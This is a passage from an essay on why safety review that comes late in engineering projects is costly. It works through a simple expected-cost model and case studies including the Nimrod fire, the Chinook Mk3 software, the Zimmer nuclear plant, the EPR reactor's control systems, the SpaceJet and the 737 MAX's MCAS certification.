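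In an invented example, an early fix takes one week of work and an early review takes half a week. The system has a 0.3 chance of containing a serious fault, and the reviewer has a 0.6 chance of finding it if it exists. If a late fix takes ten weeks, the review saves an expected 0.3 × 0.6 × (10 − 1) = 1.62 weeks, more than three times the time it takes. If a late fix takes a week and a half, the expected saving is only 0.09 weeks, so the review takes more time than it saves. The review breaks even when a late fix takes about 3.8 weeks.

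With the same invented values for everything else, the published ratios fall on both sides of that line.

| Late cost, if an early fix costs 1 | Source of the ratio | Expected saving | Does a review costing 0.5 pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.85 | Menzies and colleagues, requirements mistakes fixed in system testing | 0.15 | No |
| 5 | Boehm and Basili, small systems that are not critical | 0.72 | Yes |
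| 13 | Tan and colleagues, drone concept faults found late | 2.16 | Yes |
| 21 | Stecklein and colleagues, lowest estimate for the test phase | 3.60 | Yes |

A factor of 5 is enough to justify a half-week review here, so a builder does not need Boehm's factor of 50. But the break-even point moves quickly when the other numbers change. If d, the reviewer's chance of finding the fault, is only 0.2, the late cost L must exceed about 9.3. If d is back at 0.6 but p, the probability that the fault exists, is 0.05, L must exceed about 17.7. With the original p and d, a review that takes five weeks instead of half a week needs an L of nearly 29.

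The value of d is the most doubtful part of the model. Boehm and Basili report that peer reviews catch between 31% and 93% of defects, with a median of around 60%, but peers know the project and an outsider may not. Some faults can't be found on paper. In the drone programmes, 13 of the 58 were found only in the final flight tests, and Tan and colleagues concluded that those requirements could not have been checked without testing the whole system. The model also counts every fault the reviewer finds, including ones the builders would have noticed themselves a week later. For an independent evaluator, d should be the chance of finding a fault that the builders would otherwise have found only late.

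The model omits several costs. A reviewer's false alarm may cause needless redesign, which adds to r, while the builder may have to recreate evidence that nobody kept, which adds to L. Albin lists missed market windows, legal liability and damage to reputation as costs that could be much larger than the engineering cost of a bug. Most importantly, the model leaves out harm to users. It assumes that somebody always finds the fault and fixes it before anyone gets hurt, which was not true of the Boeing 737 MAX.

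Counting harm can make early review worthwhile even when late fixes are quick. Suppose again that a late fix takes a week and a half, but that one in a hundred of the faults that early review misses also gets past every later check and does damage worth 1,000 weeks of work. The average late cost rises from 1.5 weeks to about 11.5, and the expected saving from review rises from 0.09 weeks to about 1.9, almost four times what the review costs. But if the people harmed cannot make the builder pay, the builder's own expected saving is still 0.09 weeks, and it has no financial reason to invite the reviewer in.

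## Why is safety evidence hard to produce after a system is built?

Some safety evidence can only be recorded while the work is being done. The simple cost model treats missing evidence as an extra expense. That fits a skipped test, which the builder can usually run later, but it doesn't fit a record of the work itself. Engineers who need such a record years later have to rely on retrofitted evidence, which is assembled after the work because nobody produced it at the time. Retrofitted evidence is sometimes good enough, but sometimes it costs more than the system is worth.

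### Evidence that someone has to collect at the time

The reasons for design choices are easy to lose because the product doesn't show them. Suppose an engineer routes a fuel pipe well clear of a hot duct, either to prevent a fire or because there was already a bracket on that side. If she doesn't write down why, someone modifying the machine twenty years later can't tell whether it is safe to move the pipe, and she may have retired by then. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013), Haddon-Cave, who investigated the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, lists a shrinking pool of skilled engineers and fading corporate memory among the problems of old aircraft.

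Builders also cover parts of their work as they go. An inspector can count the steel bars in a wall before the concrete goes in, but afterwards she needs a drill, or instruments that show only part of what is there. Missing records can cause a similar problem. Each batch of steel carries a number that lets the builder look up the mill's tests, but if nobody notes which batch went into which pipe, nobody can match the results to a pipe. Similarly, an AI developer that didn't save a checkpoint can't test the model as it was at that point in training.

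Software engineers can rebuild the links between requirements and code by reading the finished program and working out what each part is for, but they risk writing the requirements to fit the code. Suppose the infusion-pump company from the earlier example had no written rule for ranking alarms and now needs one for its application. An engineer reads the alarm routine and writes that the low-battery warning takes priority over the blocked-line alarm. That ranking is wrong, but because the engineer took the requirement from the code, comparing the two won't reveal the fault.

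The evidence may also belong to a supplier. The maker of a component owns its design data, source code and test results, and the buyer gets only what the contract provides. The buyer can make access a condition of the sale before signing, but afterwards the supplier can charge whatever it likes or refuse.

Even when people could collect the evidence in time, a late deadline encourages them to wait. Weits and Stanghellini (2019), in *Misuse of safety cases*, describe the last weeks of railway signalling projects, when staff rush to gather test reports, check that documents are up to date and chase unresolved issues. Because the independent assessor's review comes at the end, like a final exam, teams are tempted to put off the safety work it will cover. If the assessor then asks for more, teams supply the minimum. The paper is testimony from two engineers who say they simplified and exaggerated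 their examples, and it doesn't measure how common the problem is.

They also describe how, after approval, any significant change to the system invalidates the safety case until the assessor has reviewed it again, so teams avoid making changes. In one example, a small error in calculating distances meant that signal operators could cancel a route by hand only if they knew that no train was approaching or that any approaching train had stopped. The restriction remained for a long time because the project team decided not to update its documents.

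### Eight helicopters without their source code

In 1995 the UK Ministry of Defence ordered 14 Chinook transport helicopters. Six were standard aircraft that flew satisfactorily from the start, according to *Report on MoD's Chinook helicopter programme* (2009) by the Public Accounts Committee, the parliamentary committee that examines government spending. The ministry wanted the other eight, known as the Mk3, for special forces and chose a modified cockpit for them. It expected these eight to cost £259 million.

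Boeing delivered the helicopters to Britain's Ministry of Defence in December 2001, and they met the specification in the contract. The ministry still couldn't use them on operations, mainly because it had too little evidence that the software in the cockpit electronics met British defence standards. The National Audit Office's *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) found that the contract hadn't required anyone to analyse the software against those standards. The ministry also hadn't secured access to the human-readable source code, so it couldn't do the analysis itself. Army Technology reported that Boeing then refused to provide the code.

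Public Finance's *MoD bought helicopters that can barely fly* (2004) reported that unreliable software limited the Ministry of Defence's helicopters to flying in clear weather and above 500 feet. But the auditors' main reason for the limits was a lack of evidence that the software was safe, and the software may have worked well. More flying wouldn't have settled the question, since a flight tests the software only in the conditions it meets. Reviewers need to see the code to find out which parts the tests have never run.

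In 2004 the auditors estimated that bringing the eight helicopters roughly up to the standard of the existing fleet would cost another £127 million, and that they would enter service in mid-2007, about nine years after the original date. After years of negotiating over a technical solution called Fix to Field, the ministry gave up in March 2007 and decided to convert the aircraft to the simpler standard of its older Chinooks. This made them less capable, but the ministry no longer had to show that the special cockpit was safe. The first converted aircraft flew in July 2009, more than seven years after delivery. In 2008 the National Audit Office put the total cost at about £422 million, and the committee expected it to go higher.

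The helicopters went into storage in 2001 because the safety evidence was missing, but other failures kept them there. The auditors concluded that the conversion would have been unnecessary if the ministry had moved faster with Fix to Field. The ministry then estimated the conversion cost without consulting Boeing, and the estimate rose by 70%. It had also left other features it considered essential out of the contract. The final bill was £163 million over the first estimate. Judging by the £127 million forecast in 2004, the flawed purchase probably accounts for most of the overrun, but this is only a rough guide because the two totals cover different repair plans.

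Grounding an unproven aircraft also carried risk. According to the committee, British troops in Afghanistan had fewer helicopters and made more dangerous journeys by road. For night missions, special forces used older Chinooks with bolt-on equipment that made them harder to fly.

An evaluator reading the draft contract in 1995 could have asked how the ministry planned to show that the software was safe. The question would have been useful only before the ministry signed. A design review halfway through development would have found the same gap, but Boeing would have had no obligation to fill it by then.

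### A nuclear plant of unknown quality

Federal rules required the builders of the William H. Zimmer nuclear plant in Moscow, Ohio, to keep evidence as they worked. The US Atomic Energy Commission gave Cincinnati Gas & Electric a construction permit in 1972, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over the earlier agency's regulatory work in 1975. The rules set 18 criteria for quality assurance, the system of inspections and records a builder uses to show that its work meets the approved design.

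In early 1981, after complaints from current and former workers and a campaign group, NRC investigators found that the company had broken 12 of the 18 criteria. Its records included false documents, and people on the site had harassed the inspectors who checked the work. The company paid a $200,000 fine and agreed to control new work properly and find out the condition of what it had already built, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Order to Show Cause and Order Immediately Suspending Construction* (1982).

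By the end of September 1982 the company had identified about 4,200 departures from requirements and decided how to handle 800 of them. Some were ordinary construction faults, such as electrical cables that ran too close together. In other cases nobody could tell whether there was a fault. About 2,400 feet of small pipe had received questionable heat treatment. Inspectors had X-rayed some welds without first smoothing the surface, so ripples could hide flaws in the images. Records of the welders' qualifications were so poor that about 100 people still working on the site had to qualify again, and the company needed a way to judge the welds made by those who had left.

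The company also started repairs too soon, redoing about 70% of the structural welds before it had finished checking them and the steel around them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) warned that workers might be laying new metal over bad metal, which would hide the evidence and could mean doing the job a third time. NRC staff had earlier made it a priority that new work should not prevent anyone from checking the old.

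On November 12, 1982, the NRC halted all safety-related construction, including repairs, and described the plant as "of indeterminate quality". Before work could resume, the company had to get an independent review of its management and draw up a new plan for verifying the construction that included an outside audit of its quality.

The Zimmer nuclear plant was 97% complete and had cost $1.7 billion. According to *Zimmer conversion is one of a kind*, an article in the trade magazine *Electrical World*, making sure that it met the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's standards would cost another $1.8 billion. In January 1984, after studying the options for 14 months, the owners decided to convert it to burn coal at a cost of $1.7 billion.

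The problems began because the company broke rules that applied from the beginning, not because review came late. Time's *Mismanagement and safety lapses endanger an Ohio plant* reported that the company had skimped on quality control to save money. Some of the $1.8 billion would have paid for repairs that the plant needed anyway. But the NRC did not establish how badly the company's quality system had failed until 1981, nine years after the permit, and by then the suspect work ran through the whole plant. If an outsider had compared the welders' records with the welds in the first year, the company could have redone a few welds and replaced whoever was falsifying documents.

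The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admitted that its inspectors could not personally check every detail that might affect safety, so it depended on the builder's own records. A regulator can therefore be involved from the start and still discover problems late. After the Zimmer nuclear plant and other troubled projects, an NRC report to Congress in 1984 recommended more team inspections, more on-site inspectors and comprehensive third-party audits, according to Three Mile Island Alert's *NUREG-1055 1984 Report to Congress on Quality Assurance*.

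### Starting from the answer

Once a system is finished, its owner has spent the money and wants to use it. Whoever writes the safety case tends to start from the conclusion that the system is safe and look for material to support it. Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, calls one result the "apologetic safety case". Nobody can afford to redesign the system, so the writer admits that something doesn't quite work as intended and explains why this is acceptable. The Military Aviation Authority's *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (2019), from the regulator of British military flying, warns that people often produce such cases when they begin after the design is final. They can only build the best argument the available evidence allows.

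People looking for evidence that a system is safe search in different places from people looking for hazards. Someone who wants to show that an aircraft is protected against fire will look for certificates, design documents and a good accident record, and will probably find them. Finding out how a fire could start requires asking where fuel might touch something hot, and then talking to the mechanics or climbing into the fuselage.

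The diagrams used in many safety cases can make matters worse. They put the main claim, such as "the system is safe", at the top and break it down into smaller claims, with evidence at the bottom. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, warns that such a diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the writer knows the answer before drawing the first box. He also complains that some diagrams are yards long and that their complexity gives false comfort.

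### The Nimrod safety case

The Nimrod was a reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown for about 30 years. On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling. The crew could not reach the fire, and that part of the fuselage had no automatic system for putting it out. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board.

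*The Nimrod Review* (2009), Haddon-Cave's report for the government, found that leaking fuel had probably touched a hot pipe. The risk came from poor design in the 1960s and from later modifications. The manufacturer added another hot-air duct in about 1979 and fitted permanent equipment for in-flight refuelling in about 1989.

A safety case should have revealed the danger. The military made safety cases compulsory for its aircraft in September 2002, and work on the Nimrod's had already begun in April 2001. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases, and the ministry's Nimrod team completed the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ended in March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the review quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

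The fire hazard was on the list as number H73. BAE Systems had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", which meant that nobody had properly assessed it. In all, the company left 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. In 2004 it gave the ministry and QinetiQ the impression that the task was complete and did not tell them how much was unfinished, according to the review's summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. That November, while the ministry was still working on the safety case, a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The review called this a missed "wake up call". After the review, BAE Systems (2009) said that it had learnt from its mistakes and deeply regretted the loss of life.

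The crews and engineers at the aircraft's base knew it best, but none of them had helped to write its safety case, and very few knew the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave found similar faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who had never seen the equipment wrote them, and for old aircraft they often did little more than dig through decades-old design documents, which he called "archaeology". A design document from the 1960s describes the aircraft as its designers intended it, but not how 30 years of flying have worn it.

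Haddon-Cave did not think that a safety case written after 30 years was bound to fail. In a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that this one was done badly, and that skilled and careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

They also worked in an organisation under strain. The review's chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes how years of budget cuts and reorganisations drew attention away from airworthiness. In 1998 a team of inspectors warned that the Nimrod force was short of people and experience, but officials dismissed the warning as emotive and lacking evidence. The leader of the ministry's Nimrod team had to cut costs, support two wars and keep the aircraft flying past its planned retirement because its replacement was late.

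Lateness did contribute, because those involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of flying, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. Nobody could have made that assumption about a new design. An earlier safety case would also have given the manufacturer a chance to move the pipes before the fleet spent decades flying with them.

### What a late assessment can still do

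Many systems in use are older than the rules that now apply to them. If evaluators refused to assess them without the original evidence, the systems would have to be either scrapped or used unexamined. New purchases can have the same problem. Sedlmayr (2025), the notice for an aviation lecture, describes preparing part of the safety case for Britain's newest Chinook, which is based on a 60-year-old design, without asking everyone to start from scratch.

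Haddon-Cave argued that old aircraft can fly safely for many years if their owners spend enough on them and collect good data. He wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. The government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name, according to Atherton (2014), a presentation from the military regulator.

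His advice on old systems came partly from Kelly and John McDermid, also of York. They think it is counter-productive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written during development. The assessor should start with how people use the equipment now, identify the hazards, check whether the controls work and decide which risks to address first. The argument should be that the owner controls the risks, since no system is absolutely safe.

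The Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) sets out a similar procedure for equipment already in service without a safety case. The team briefly reviews what the equipment does in a structured way, then brainstorms the hazards. It compares the likely risks with accident and defect records and with what users say, and checks whether existing precautions are adequate. The depth of the work depends on the equipment's age and condition, the hazards, and how much longer people will be exposed to them. The team records any gaps and recommends how to close them.

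Under the procedure, staff should also try to refute the evidence in a safety case throughout the system's life. They may conclude that the system is not safe enough, and the person responsible for the risk then decides whether to use it. Both points guard against the apologetic safety case. But according to the same guidance, "the majority, and most likely all" of an old system's hazards should already be known. That is close to the assumption that undermined the Nimrod safety case, and a team that believes it will put less effort into looking for unidentified hazards.

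A sound late assessment must also be honest about what its substitutes for the missing evidence can't show.

| Missing evidence | What an assessor can do instead | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for design choices | Analyse the hazards afresh and interview designers and maintainers | Which dangers the designers had in mind, and so which changes are risky |
| Inspections of hidden parts | Scan the parts, or open up a sample | The condition of parts outside the sample |
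| Links from requirements to code | Write the requirements from the system's intended use, then compare them with the code | Whether the original team left out a requirement that the assessor also misses |
| A supplier's data | Buy access, replace the component or restrict its use | Anything inside the component that outside tests do not reveal |

### What service history can show

Years of safe use are evidence that a system is safe, but they can't rule out rare accidents. If a particular kind of accident happens at a constant average rate of r per year across a fleet, the chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−rT). At one accident every ten years (r = 0.1), the chance of 30 years without one is e^(−3), or about 5%. So 30 years without that accident makes a rate above one in ten years unlikely, but is compatible with one in 20 or one in 50. In general, T years without an accident rule out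 rates above about 3/T at 95% confidence.

The calculation assumes that the equipment and its use stayed the same. The Nimrod gained its permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, only about 12 years of the record applied to the aircraft in that form. By the same rule, those years could rule out only rates above about one accident every four years. The aircraft were also getting older, and the air force was flying them harder in Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The ministry's 2024 procedure requires contractors to show that past experience applies to an updated system. It also calls for a review of the safety case when the system's role or environment changes or it stays in use beyond its design life.

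Service records are more useful for finding hazards than for proving safety, because minor faults are much more common than disasters. Fuel leaks on the Nimrod dated back to the 1970s, but people had come to accept them as normal. The ministry didn't track whether leaks were becoming more frequent, and it hadn't analysed past failures of the hot-air ducts. Those records couldn't have proved the aircraft safe, but they could have led someone to ask where the leaking fuel was going.

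## What goes wrong when serious review comes only at the end?

Late review can go wrong even when the evaluator is competent and the evidence exists. If the evaluator finds a serious fault, the project may stall while the builders undo finished work. The evaluator may also face pressure to accept the product because many people have already spent money on it. The builders may also keep changing the product during the review, so that the verdict applies to a version they no longer sell.

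Stalled projects are the easiest of these failures to see. A reactor that opens years late makes the news, and so did the eight Chinook helicopters that Britain kept in storage. When an evaluator gives in to pressure, there is little evidence of it unless an accident follows, so the public record probably makes late reviewers look firmer than they are.

### One reactor design, three regulators

The EPR is a large nuclear reactor that the French company Areva developed. Like other reactors, it has control systems, which run the plant in normal conditions, and safety systems, which take over when something goes wrong. Engineers try to keep the two independent, because the plant most needs its safety systems when the control systems have failed. If the two systems exchange a lot of data, a fault in one may disable the other.

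In 2009 the nuclear regulators of Britain, France and Finland were all assessing the EPR, and each had concluded that its control and safety systems were too closely connected. Their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009) said that the original design did not comply with the principle of independence. Areva and its customers agreed to change it. According to World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems*, Areva pointed out that nobody had questioned the actual safety of the reactor. The regulators had, however, questioned whether its safety systems were adequate.

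The three countries were at different stages when the problem came up.

| Country | State of its EPR in 2009 | When the regulator raised the problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Olkiluoto 3, under construction since 2005 | December 2008 | The regulator approved the overall architecture in April 2014 and asked for further studies |
| Britain | A design on paper | April 2009 | The regulator closed the issue in 2010, after design changes |
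| France | Flamanville 3, under construction | October 2009 | The regulator told the owner, EDF, to look at alternative designs |

Britain had the simplest task, because no British EPR existed and its regulator, then part of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), was still partway through the Generic Design Assessment. HSE formally raised its concern in a 2009 letter to Areva and EDF, *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture*. The companies modified the design, and HSE declared itself satisfied the next year (World Nuclear News, *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*). If the companies had failed to satisfy it, HSE could have left the control systems out of its acceptance and dealt with them later under a separate licence.

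Areva and its partner Siemens had been building Finland's Olkiluoto 3 plant for more than three years before the regulator, STUK, first queried its control systems, so they had to rework the electronics with construction well under way. World Nuclear News' *Stuk requests more details on EPR systems* reported that the plant would probably gain a separate analogue back-up alongside its digital systems. STUK had also asked for clearer documents, because it couldn't tell from the existing ones how the designers meant to keep the systems that back each other up independent. It did not approve the architecture until April 2014, and even then it wanted more analysis of what could happen if the control system failed (Dalton, 2014, *Finland Regulator Approves Design Of Olkiluoto-3 I&C System*).

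The French regulator wrote to EDF that it was not certain the current architecture could be shown to be safe. It told EDF to study other options while still trying to justify that architecture. This account relies on a rough translation of the letter by WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power.

Eleven years later, regulators from five countries summarised the outcome in MDEP's *Common Positions on the EPR Instrumentation and Controls Design* (2020). They had found problems in the links between systems, and a few cases where less important equipment could affect more important equipment, for example by drawing on the same electrical supply. They had found no significant problem with the digital platform on which the safety systems run. The designers had modified parts of the system in response. The regulators also warned that a back-up does not always make a plant safer, because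 staff have to maintain and calibrate it, and most faults that disable several safety systems at once come from mistakes in that work. A back-up added late therefore brings extra maintenance, and the risk of such mistakes, for as long as the plant runs.

### How much of Finland's delay came from the control systems?

TVO, the owner of Olkiluoto 3, and the reactor's builders both blamed the control systems for long delays. TVO warned that the start could slip from 2014 to 2016 because the design of these systems had not gone to plan (POWER, *Latest Olkiluoto EPR Delay Puts Project 8 Years Behind Original Schedule*). In September 2014 Areva moved commercial operation to 2018, giving the approval of the control systems as the main reason for the recent delays (Dalton, 2014, *New Startup Date For Olkiluoto-3 Is 2018, Areva Announces*).

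The control systems explain perhaps four of the plant's fourteen years of delay, on a rough count that takes the two announcements at face value. TVO had originally expected the plant to start in 2009, so it was already about five years late before the first announcement. It did not begin regular operation until 2023, nine years after STUK approved the architecture. Neither company was neutral. Areva described the approval as a four-year exchange with TVO, while TVO said that the builders were responsible for the schedule.

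France's experience also suggests that most of the delay had other causes. EDF connected the Flamanville 3 reactor to the grid in December 2024, about twelve years late. The reactor's best-known problems were defective welds and flawed steel in its vessel.

The same objection, raised in Finland and Britain within a few months of each other, took more than five years to settle in Finland and under two in Britain. This comparison is also imperfect, because Areva was working on the problem for three regulators at once, and the British design probably benefited from work that the Finnish and French projects had made urgent. World Nuclear News attributed part of the difficulty to the advanced state of construction in Finland and France, and noted that the British and American systems required the studies to be complete before building began.

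STUK had been involved since before construction, so it was not a late reviewer in the usual sense. The problem arose because Finland let construction start before anyone had settled this part of the design.

### The SpaceJet

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries launched a regional airliner, later named the SpaceJet, in 2008. It was Japan's first attempt at an airliner in about half a century, and the company planned to deliver the first plane in 2013. At one point airlines had more than 400 on order. Mitsubishi revised the schedule six times and cancelled the project in February 2023.

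In January 2017, when four test aircraft were already flying, Mitsubishi announced that it would move components in the avionics bay, which holds the aircraft's electronics, and reroute wiring. The existing layout did not account for extreme events such as a water leak or an explosion in the bay, according to the trade publication AIN (2017). The change delayed the first delivery by two years, to mid-2020.

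Reporters on the same conference call disagreed about who had found the fault. AIN credited the certification authorities, while FlightGlobal credited the manufacturer's own design review in Nagoya. FlightGlobal later reported that in March 2016 Mitsubishi had brought in Alex Bellamy, who had just helped certify Bombardier's CSeries airliner, to manage the programme. By October it was clear that parts of the design did not comply, and Bellamy called in engineers from the American firm AeroTec to audit it. On any of these accounts, the problem surfaced almost a year after the first flight and a few months after Bellamy arrived.

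Mitsubishi said the data from its four test aircraft remained valid because the change did not affect how the aeroplane flew. The company still needed new aircraft to test the new layout. The first was close to final assembly in mid-2018, about a year and a half after the announcement.

Mitsubishi Heavy Industries' *完成機事業への取組みと課題* (2023), a presentation to a government panel, lists what the company thought had gone wrong in its aircraft business. It had hired foreign certification experts too late and had focused on the next milestone, such as the first flight, at the expense of the whole programme. It had also managed the gates between phases poorly, so design changes after manufacturing began forced it to redo work. Staged review is meant to prevent such rework, but it does little good if none of the reviewers know what to look for.

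Japan's regulator was involved early, but this did not prevent the redesign. According to MLIT's *型式証明への取組み* (2023), the transport ministry set up a technical review centre at the development site in 2004, three years before the company applied for certification. The centre had 73 staff by 2011. The ministry also invited FAA specialists to Japan in 2005 and 2006 to discuss how to assess the structure and flight performance.

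One likely reason is that the reviewers and the builders were both still learning. Japan had not certified an airliner of its own since the YS-11 in the 1960s, and Mitsubishi's most relevant experience was a business jet from around 1980. Aircraft had since come to depend on software and electronics. Japan's trade ministry explained that nobody can check all of that by testing a finished aircraft, so the manufacturer also has to show throughout development that its process is sound (METI, 2024).

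The role of certification trouble in the SpaceJet's cancellation is less clear. When Mitsubishi announced the cancellation, it said its main lessons were that it had initially understood certification poorly and lacked the money for a long development, according to AIN's *Mitsubishi Heavy Finally Axes SpaceJet Program* (2023). METI gave four causes that worked together: inexperience with certification, inexperience with foreign suppliers, a worse market than expected, and the way the government had supported the project. The first two were connected because each redesign changed what Mitsubishi needed from its suppliers, who then charged more and delivered late.

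The aircraft might have failed commercially even if it had needed no redesign. American airlines have agreements with their pilots' unions that limit regional jets to 39,000 kg, and the main SpaceJet model weighed 39,600 kg. Mitsubishi had expected the unions to relax the limit, but they never did. In 2018 two American customers accounted for 67% of the firm orders, and neither could have flown the aircraft under the existing agreements. By 2023 Mitsubishi thought certification was about 70% complete and would need around ¥100 billion a year for several more years. The company would then have had to develop a lighter version for the United States.

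Delay still made the decision worse, because each extra year cost money and let competitors catch up. The company noted that some of its technology now needed updating. An aircraft certified in 2015 would have faced the same weight limit, but it would have cost far less to develop and had better technology than its rivals.

### How the 737 MAX's flight software grew

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and airlines flew it until two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both crashes involved software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS).

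MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing first added MCAS to make the aircraft handle acceptably in tight turns at high speed. Boeing then found in flight tests that the aircraft also handled badly near a stall at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit on each movement from 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. The software could now act in ordinary phases of flight, such as just after take-off, and a single faulty sensor could trigger it.

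After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked a team of specialists from NASA, its own staff and nine foreign regulators to review how it had certified the flight controls. In JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the team wrote that MCAS had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system". Boeing had not properly revisited the assumptions it had made for the earlier version.

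Boeing made the important assumption that pilots would recognise a malfunction within one second and react within three more. At 0.27 degrees per second, MCAS would move the stabiliser only 1.08 degrees in those four seconds, which a pilot could easily correct. But MCAS could keep moving it for about nine seconds before reaching its new limit. JATR found no study that supported the FAA's guidance on reaction times. A NASA experiment with working airline pilots had found much slower responses, even to events the pilots expected.

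JATR also questioned a calculation in the safety analysis. Boeing had classed an MCAS malfunction as "hazardous", which meant its probability could be no higher than one in ten million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the chance that the system would fail by one in a thousand, because the aircraft would seldom be in the relevant flight conditions. This allowed MCAS itself to fail as often as once in 10,000. In JATR's view, the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance for choosing test flights and didn't belong in this calculation. Without it, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times more reliable.

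### What the FAA knew, and when

The FAA's test pilots learnt in the summer of 2016 that MCAS had become more powerful, Gates (2021) reported in *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight*, but the FAA engineers responsible for certifying the system did not know. Boeing never sent those engineers certification documents describing the more powerful version, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020), which summarised a timeline compiled by the Department of Transportation's inspector general (OIG, 2020).

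The rest of the FAA worked from old information. Shortly after the change, an FAA official agreed to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manuals and training material. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that the official told investigators nobody had mentioned the new version. As a result, the FAA board that decides what training pilots need did not fully understand the system either.

JATR found that Boeing's plans and its preliminary safety assessment still described the earlier version of MCAS. The FAA received a summary of the hazard analysis only at type inspection authorisation, when it clears an aircraft for its official certification flights. JATR called this "much too late" for the agency to influence the design. Because the MAX was a new version of an approved aircraft, many of its documents were revisions of older ones. The description of MCAS was scattered among them, and the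 detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal files.

JATR thought that earlier knowledge would have changed the outcome. MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the regulations had not foreseen, and an FAA engineer who understood this would probably have raised it with Boeing in an issue paper. JATR believed such a paper would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the hinged surface that pilots use to raise the nose. JATR's reviewers already knew about the crashes, and the FAA's engineers might have missed the danger. But whether the stabiliser could overpower the elevator was a standard question for specialists in flight controls.

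The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. About 1,500 people worked in the Boeing organisation authorised to act for the agency, while the FAA office that oversaw them had 45 people, 24 of them engineers. The FAA at first delegated the acceptance of about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, and more as the project went on. It initially kept responsibility for the documents on the safety of MCAS, but later delegated those to Boeing too.

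### Was it pressure?

The pressure in this case fell mainly on Boeing's own staff. JATR found signs of "undue pressure" on the employees who made decisions on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA's oversight office had reached the same conclusion from its own interviews. These employees also had to try to solve problems inside Boeing before taking them to the FAA's engineers, and had to report on any conversation they had with those engineers. Boeing also had a financial reason to keep the MAX looking like the older 737. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training, and drawing attention to a powerful new flight-control function could have led the FAA to require that training.

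The FAA engineers who might have objected to MCAS did not have the facts, and none of the reviews describes one who saw the danger and approved the system to save Boeing's schedule. The Department of Transportation OIG concluded in 2021 that both Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, and that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. It blamed weak guidance on adding new technology to old models, poor communication, and a structure that did not make Boeing's authorised staff independent enough.

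Pressure and ignorance are compatible explanations here, though. By the time of the change, Boeing had built the aircraft, flown it and sold thousands, so everybody involved had reasons to regard the new MCAS as an adjustment. If the FAA had insisted on treating it as a new system, it would have had to reopen nearly finished work. An employee whose manager wants the certificate on time has a strong incentive not to suggest that.

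### What changed after the crashes

The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once for each event and never overpower the pilots.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act the following month. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including those that act without a pilot's command, and the FAA must approve the people inside companies who make decisions on its behalf. The law also extended whistleblower protection to employees and contractors of aircraft manufacturers, according to the Senate Commerce Committee. Whistleblowers later told the committee that FAA offices were still understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure remained.

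The FAA agreed to all 14 recommendations the inspector general made in 2021, but two were still open in June 2026. One is to update the rule that lets a manufacturer certify a changed aircraft based mostly on the old one's certification, so that the rule deals properly with new technology. The other is to clarify the procedures of the FAA group that reviews how pilots will operate an aircraft, and to keep written records of that group's approvals. Both address weaknesses that contributed to the MCAS failure.

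Certification has been much slower for Boeing's later aircraft. In 2021 the FAA told the company that its 777X, a large new long-distance airliner, was not ready for type inspection authorisation because the design data were not mature enough. The FAA had accepted the MAX's hazard summary at the same stage. Boeing originally planned to deliver the 777X in 2020, but in October 2025 it postponed delivery to 2027 and took a $4.9 billion charge.

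The smallest and largest versions of the MAX, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, entered 2026 without certificates, although Boeing had planned to deliver them in 2019 and 2020. One cause of the delay was an engine anti-icing system that could overheat and damage the engine housing if pilots left it on in dry air. Boeing asked the FAA to certify the MAX 7 with the flaw and let the company fix it later. It pointed out that MAX aircraft already in service had the same system and that the FAA had told their pilots to limit its use. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024 after members of Congress criticized it, and had to redesign the system before the MAX 7 could be certified.

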